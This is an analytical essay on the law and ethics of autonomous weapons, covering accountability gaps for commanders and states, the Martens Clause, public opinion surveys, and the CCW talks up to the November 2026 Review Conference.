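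Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law, examined what she called the "alleged" gap at the ICRC's 2016 meeting. She thought that proving causation would be no harder than when a human subordinate fires, because the attack would not have happened without the commander's order. The difficulty was the commander's state of mind, because prosecutors at the International Criminal Court would have to show that the commander intended to attack civilians or knew for certain that this would happen. The commander in the valley did neither, and even a reckless commander would probably escape conviction.

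Other courts can apply a lower standard. The 1977 Additional Protocol requires states to make "wilful" attacks on civilians a crime, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted "wilful" to include accepting the risk of such an attack. A national court could therefore convict a commander who launched the drone despite thinking that families might be on the road, but probably not one who never thought of them. The United States and some other military powers have not ratified the protocol, though Gaeta argued that customary law generally accepts the lower standard too.

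She saw no gap in the responsibility of states. A state can be liable without a guilty state of mind, and it must make full reparation to the victims, including compensation. An ordinary malfunction does not excuse the state, which would have to prove that the incident was completely unexpected and that no reasonable precaution could have prevented it.

This is the best answer to the gap for anyone concerned mainly with the victims, and it gives governments a financial reason to test their weapons. But it still requires a breach of the law, and the law of war allows some civilian deaths. Gaeta may also have become less confident about the commander's part in the crime. She returned to the question of whose act such an attack is in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, reports her view that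 it is unclear whether an attack that results from a system's failure counts as the commander's act.

### A cause but no reason

The ICRC accepts that armies can assign responsibility to whoever activates the weapon, or to the manufacturer if it malfunctions, and that this answers the legal question to some extent. Its moral objection is that the commander's intention doesn't extend to each attack. If the family's relatives ask why the drone hit the tractor, an engineer can tell them the cause, that the tractor matched the signature, but nobody can give them a reason, because nobody judged that this vehicle ought to be destroyed. A person controlling the weapon might have noticed the children and held fire.

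The commander does have a general reason to offer. She believed that any armoured vehicle in the valley that morning would belong to the enemy. If the drone had hit a tank, this would have been a fairly complete answer. Even the ICRC accepts that a person may choose a group of targets, so part of the disagreement is over how loosely the commander may define the group.

The commander's reason for the attack was false in the case of the tractor. An artillery officer whose shell drifts into a farmhouse can't give the farmer's family a reason either, but his shell didn't go where he aimed it, whereas the drone did what its makers designed it to do. Punishing the commander afterwards would not remove that difference. Limits on the area, time and type of target would do more, because they bring what the drone does closer to what she intends. They would not help much with a weapon that keeps learning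 after it has been tested. The ICRC thinks such a weapon would effectively sever the link between intention and outcome.

### Failures that nobody can specify

UNIDIR's later work returned to the problem of failures that testing does not reveal. Suppose a drone's tests gave no hint that it might mistake a tractor for a tank. Spazian and colleagues, drawing on a 2021 UNIDIR study, report that one could not reasonably accuse the army of ignoring that risk. Yet all autonomous systems fail, so the army knew that the drone eventually would, though not when or how. UNIDIR called this the "known unknowns" paradox and did not resolve it.

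Vaccines raise a similar problem. Their makers know that a few patients will react badly, but not which ones, and some countries compensate those patients without asking who was at fault. Knowing that failures will occur is a good reason to set up a compensation fund, but it doesn't show that a particular commander is guilty of a particular death.

An error rate measured in testing is a reason to hold the people who approved the weapon accountable. If tests show one wrong target in every 500 attacks and the army plans 5,000 attacks, officials should expect about ten such errors and can't later call them unforeseeable. They may not know the true rate, because battlefields differ from test ranges, but then they have to explain why they approved the weapon without knowing it. Spazian and colleagues also report that if states require people to understand and anticipate such complex systems, those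 people may bear more responsibility than users of conventional weapons.

### Are soldiers any more accountable?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that wars between humans have the same accountability gap. A reliable missile sometimes malfunctions, and a soldier may honestly mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank. No one has committed a crime in either case. Heller concluded that the gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one.

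A "larger" accountability gap can mean either more deaths for which nobody can be blamed or a greater share of such deaths. Suppose that soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians on a mission, and courts could fairly blame someone for four of the deaths. Machines on the same mission would wrongly kill five, and courts could blame nobody for them. The number of deaths without a culprit would fall from six to five, but their share would rise from 60 to 100 per cent. Sparrow's premise concerns the share, because he condemns weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. The civilians would surely care more that five of them survive. So if machines did save lives, the gap alone would be a weak reason to forbid them, unless armies that never face punishment became careless and the number of deaths rose again.

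Bo accepts that the existing gap is real but denies that it is inevitable. She doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because there are no good statistics on soldiers' targeting errors and armies are mostly combining people with machines, not replacing them. She cites the magazine +972's report on Lavender, a system that Israel used to mark people as targets in Gaza. One source said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was male.

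Here a person approved every attack, so someone could always be held responsible, but courts could blame the wrong person. Bo points to research on aviation, where automated systems took over more of the flying while pilots remained responsible for accidents. When she wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. She expects the law to shift its focus from direct intent to foreseeable risk, and from people who launch attacks to people who fail to supervise them.

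A standard based on risk would hold the reckless commander in the valley liable but not the careful one, which seems right. Punishing failures of supervision is riskier, because the nearest supervisor may be an analyst with 20 seconds per target, and the officers who set that pace would be more to blame.

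## Public conscience, social values and the talks since 2015

Existing humanitarian law includes the Martens Clause, which appeals to public conscience in cases that no treaty regulates. This is awkward for governments that want to rely on existing law, because a lawyer who takes the clause seriously may have to ask the same moral question that UNIDIR wanted states to ask.

### A compromise from 1899

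The clause takes its name from Friedrich Martens, a lawyer in the Russian delegation at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Delegates were drafting rules for war on land and could not agree how an occupying army should treat civilians who took up arms against it. The great powers wanted to be free to execute them. Belgium and other small states, which expected to be occupied, objected. Martens proposed a sentence for the preamble stating that, until states had a more complete code, people in war would remain protected by principles drawn from "the usages established between civilized nations", "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience".

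Later treaties repeat the sentence with small changes. The 1977 Additional Protocol and the CCW's preamble replace the usages of civilised nations with "established custom" and the requirements of conscience with its "dictates".

Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. On the strong reading, a weapon that offends the public conscience is illegal even if no treaty mentions it. In 2018 Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons would fail this test. On the weaker reading, the clause stops governments from claiming that whatever the treaties leave out is allowed, and it helps lawyers interpret existing rules, but a court would need a treaty or an established custom to declare a weapon unlawful.

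The International Court of Justice had a chance to settle this in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which the General Assembly had requested. Britain argued that the Martens clause could not make a weapon illegal by itself. Russia, Martens's own country, argued that the clause no longer applied because states had since completed the code. The court said that the clause undoubtedly still applied and was an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not use it to outlaw nuclear weapons.

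Campaigners cite two weapons that troubled people's consciences before the law prohibited them. In the early 1990s armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. Some officials thought these must be lawful, since it seemed odd to forbid blinding someone whom the law allows soldiers to kill. Deliberate blinding still repelled people, and in 1995 the parties to the CCW banned the lasers before any army had used them widely. The second weapon was the anti-personnel mine. The preamble to the 1997 treaty banning it acknowledges the role of public conscience and cites the call for a total ban as evidence.

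Both cases fit the weaker reading better. If revulsion had already made these weapons illegal, states would hardly have needed new treaties, and the countries that stayed out of the mine treaty, including the United States, Russia and China, could not lawfully have kept using mines. Public conscience gave governments a reason to negotiate, and the treaties created the prohibition. Public conscience can also weaken, as in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty.

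### Asking the public

Anyone who appeals to the public conscience has to explain how we could know what it dictates. Opinion polls are the obvious evidence. The political scientist Charli Carpenter published an early poll in 2013 that asked Americans how they felt about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war. Ipsos later polled people in many countries about using systems in war that select and attack targets without human intervention.

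| Survey | Who answered | Opposed | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | 55% | 26% |
| Ipsos, 2017 | Adults in 23 countries | 56% | 24% |
| Ipsos, 2018 | Adults in 26 countries | 61% | 22% |
| Ipsos, 2020–21 | Adults in 28 countries | 61% | 21% |

In Carpenter's survey, 39 per cent of all respondents were "strongly" opposed. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, two-thirds of the opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half said the weapons would be unaccountable.

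The results are consistent, but most respondents had probably given the subject little thought. Ipsos also told people, before asking its question, that the UN was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of these weapons, which may have led some to suspect a problem.

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, tested how firm such opposition is. In experiments published in 2016, he presented different groups of Americans with different circumstances. Support for developing autonomous weapons was significantly higher among people who read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. People were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American soldiers. Horowitz concluded that nobody should make confident claims about what the public thinks of a technology it has not yet seen.

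A later experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, published in 2024, examined the reasons behind the opposition. Americans' attitudes depended significantly on whether they believed the machines made more mistakes than weapons operated by people. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity made people more likely to object. This is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos respondents who said the weapons would cross a moral line. One explanation is that people readily agree with a moral reason when a pollster offers it, but change their minds mostly over how many people will die by mistake. If so, reliable machines could remove much of the public opposition that campaigners now cite.

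Lin had warned the April 2015 CCW meeting against doing ethics by survey, and he did not think disgust could settle the matter either. He was right on both points, since majorities have supported slavery and people have felt disgust at interracial marriage and the first organ transplants. Still, it would be a mistake to ignore such feelings, because they may be an early sign of a wrong that nobody has yet described well, as they arguably were with blinding lasers. A feeling deserves more weight if people still have it after learning the facts and hearing what might be lost by giving up the weapon. Horowitz's method comes closer to testing this than a single question does, and his results suggest that the public conscience is less settled than the figure of 61 per cent implies.

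### Whose values?

UNIDIR's paper includes social and cultural values in ethics, which gives surveys a more suitable use in showing what a society cares about. A defence ministry has practical reasons to want that information, since soldiers may distrust a weapon they find repugnant, and allies may refuse to fight beside it.

But opinion varied by country in the 2018 Ipsos poll. In Türkiye 78 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, and in South Korea 74 per cent did, compared with 52 per cent in the United States. In India about half were in favour. South Korea's factories are among the most automated in the world, so its result casts some doubt on UNIDIR's idea that familiarity with machines leads people to trust them.

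We should also hesitate to explain these figures by culture. India has fought wars with two nuclear-armed neighbours, and Horowitz found that fear of rivals increases support among Americans too. An Indian and a Swede could share values and still answer differently because they face different dangers.

The 1899 Martens Clause addressed whose values count by mentioning only "civilized" nations, a term that then excluded most of the world. No alternative is neutral. Counting people gives India and China enormous weight, while counting governments gives Panama the same weight as either. Neither method gives special weight to the people most likely to face autonomous weapons, and Ipsos did not poll in Yemen, Sudan or Libya.

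However, the parties to a treaty do not need to share a moral theory. One government may want a person to approve each attack because it believes this respects the enemy, and another because it distrusts software, but both can sign the same rule. Differences in values make agreement hardest when diplomats try to write the reasons into the text, as the later CCW talks showed.

### Ethics in the talks, 2015 to 2019

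The April 2015 meeting had no mandate to negotiate, so it could only discuss ethics. At the end of 2016, the parties to the CCW replaced these informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the options that states put before the group, which ranged from a binding treaty to no further legal measures.

In April 2018, just before one of the group's sessions, the ICRC released its report on ethics and submitted it to the delegates as a working paper. The report drew on a round table the ICRC had held in Geneva in August 2017. States have long recognised the ICRC as a guardian of humanitarian law, so its argument that ethics provides a separate ground for human control was harder to dismiss than the same argument from a campaign group.

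The ICRC report cites UNIDIR's ethics paper among the work of bodies that had raised ethical concerns. This is the clearest trace of the paper in the diplomatic record, though a small one. The citation shows that someone at the ICRC knew the paper and thought it helped to show how widespread the concern was. Showing influence would take more, such as a delegation that changed its position after reading the paper, or a draft that borrowed its distinction between what a state can use and what it should use. The ICRC had heard similar concerns from Heyns, philosophers and governments, and would very probably have reached the same conclusions without the paper.

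In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, with an opening text affirming that international law, "as well as relevant ethical perspectives", should guide the group's continued work. This gave ethics formal recognition, which is roughly what UNIDIR had asked for. But the phrase applies only to the diplomats' discussions and places no demand on commanders or weapons designers. The principles themselves cover such matters as humanitarian law, human responsibility, weapons reviews and the risk of theft by terrorists, but do not mention ethics.

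### The rolling text

In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, worked from a draft that he revised between sessions.

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has two openly ethical passages. One repeats the Martens Clause in the words of the CCW's preamble. The other recommends that states operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command, with humans assessing the legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations". The text does not use the word "dignity". It also recommends restricting the weapons to "military objects", which, read literally, would rule out attacks aimed at soldiers. Such attacks matter most to defenders of dignity, but the stated purpose of the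 restriction is to protect civilians.

Even this limited ethical content caused difficulty. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that in January the chair presented changes, including separating legal from ethical obligations. This is reasonable because a soldier needs to know which instructions could get him prosecuted, but it also makes the ethical obligations easier to remove.

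Support for rules was growing elsewhere. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. The resolution listed ethical concerns alongside humanitarian, legal, security and technological ones. De Silva de Alwis (2026) reports in *Weaponization of Technology and human centric approaches* that 156 states backed a third resolution in the Assembly's First Committee on 6 November 2025. Russia voted against it, as it had before, and so did the United States, which had supported the first two.

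In Geneva in September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The ICRC (2026) wanted any treaty to go further and prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

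### What the United States and Russia removed

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the Thursday, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft. He had already dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that could not comply with the law, because some delegations objected to the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records that Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the paragraph's removal. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum it could accept.

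The larger cuts came on the final day, behind closed doors. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, says that American and Russian diplomats worked on the text for about 15 hours. They removed the clause on ethical considerations, the requirements that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and a provision that humans verify AI-identified targets before a strike. The two delegations had about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

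The Martens wording is not among the deletions that NV lists. A dispute over it would have been odd, because every party to the CCW has already accepted it in the preamble. Human control also survived, but on narrower grounds. When in den Bosch presented the adopted report the following week, he described a requirement of human control and judgement "to ensure compliance with international law" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript). If control is only a means of complying with the law, it is no longer needed once a machine can comply as well without it. The deleted clause on ethics would have given states another reason to keep a person involved.

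At that meeting, Russia said that humanitarian law already applied in full, that it had seen no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It added that the weapons had big advantages and could reduce the harm done in war. This last point is an ethical argument close to Arkin's, but Arkin's requires evidence that the machines behave better. A rule on reliability would help to provide that evidence.

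The American delegate had made a narrower point on 3 September. He said that states belong to different treaties, so the text must state existing law accurately and clearly mark anything that is not law. That justifies putting ethical considerations in a separate sentence but doesn't explain why the sentence had to be deleted. The deletions are harder to understand because the Pentagon's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons has provisions similar to several of those removed in Geneva, as Tan Jingjing (2026) notes in a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. President Trump ordered a revision of that directive in June 2026, and his diplomats may have wanted to avoid endorsing provisions that the Pentagon might soon drop.

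Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations. A United Nations transcript of the last day records Türkiye's view that the references to human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control, and that the work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Türkiye has not joined the 1977 Additional Protocol and did not want the report to bring in that treaty's duties indirectly. It also wanted to protect its arms research and industry. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, no country's respondents were more opposed to autonomous weapons than Türkiye's.

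### The Review Conference of November 2026

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described even the reduced report as a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. The CCW's Review Conference could have begun negotiations in November, as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed. A clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

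Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the last night. He writes for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. The "protocol" became an "instrument", which left open whether it would be binding. In the text at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

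The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to develop an instrument by consensus by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed less favourably. Any of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision under the consensus rule, so even a large majority of governments with public support can't adopt a rule there on its own.

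Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to make them outside the CCW. Supporters of the mine ban did this in the 1990s after the CCW produced only partial limits on mines. A treaty made this way could restore the ethical language that the United States and Russia deleted, but neither country would have to sign it.
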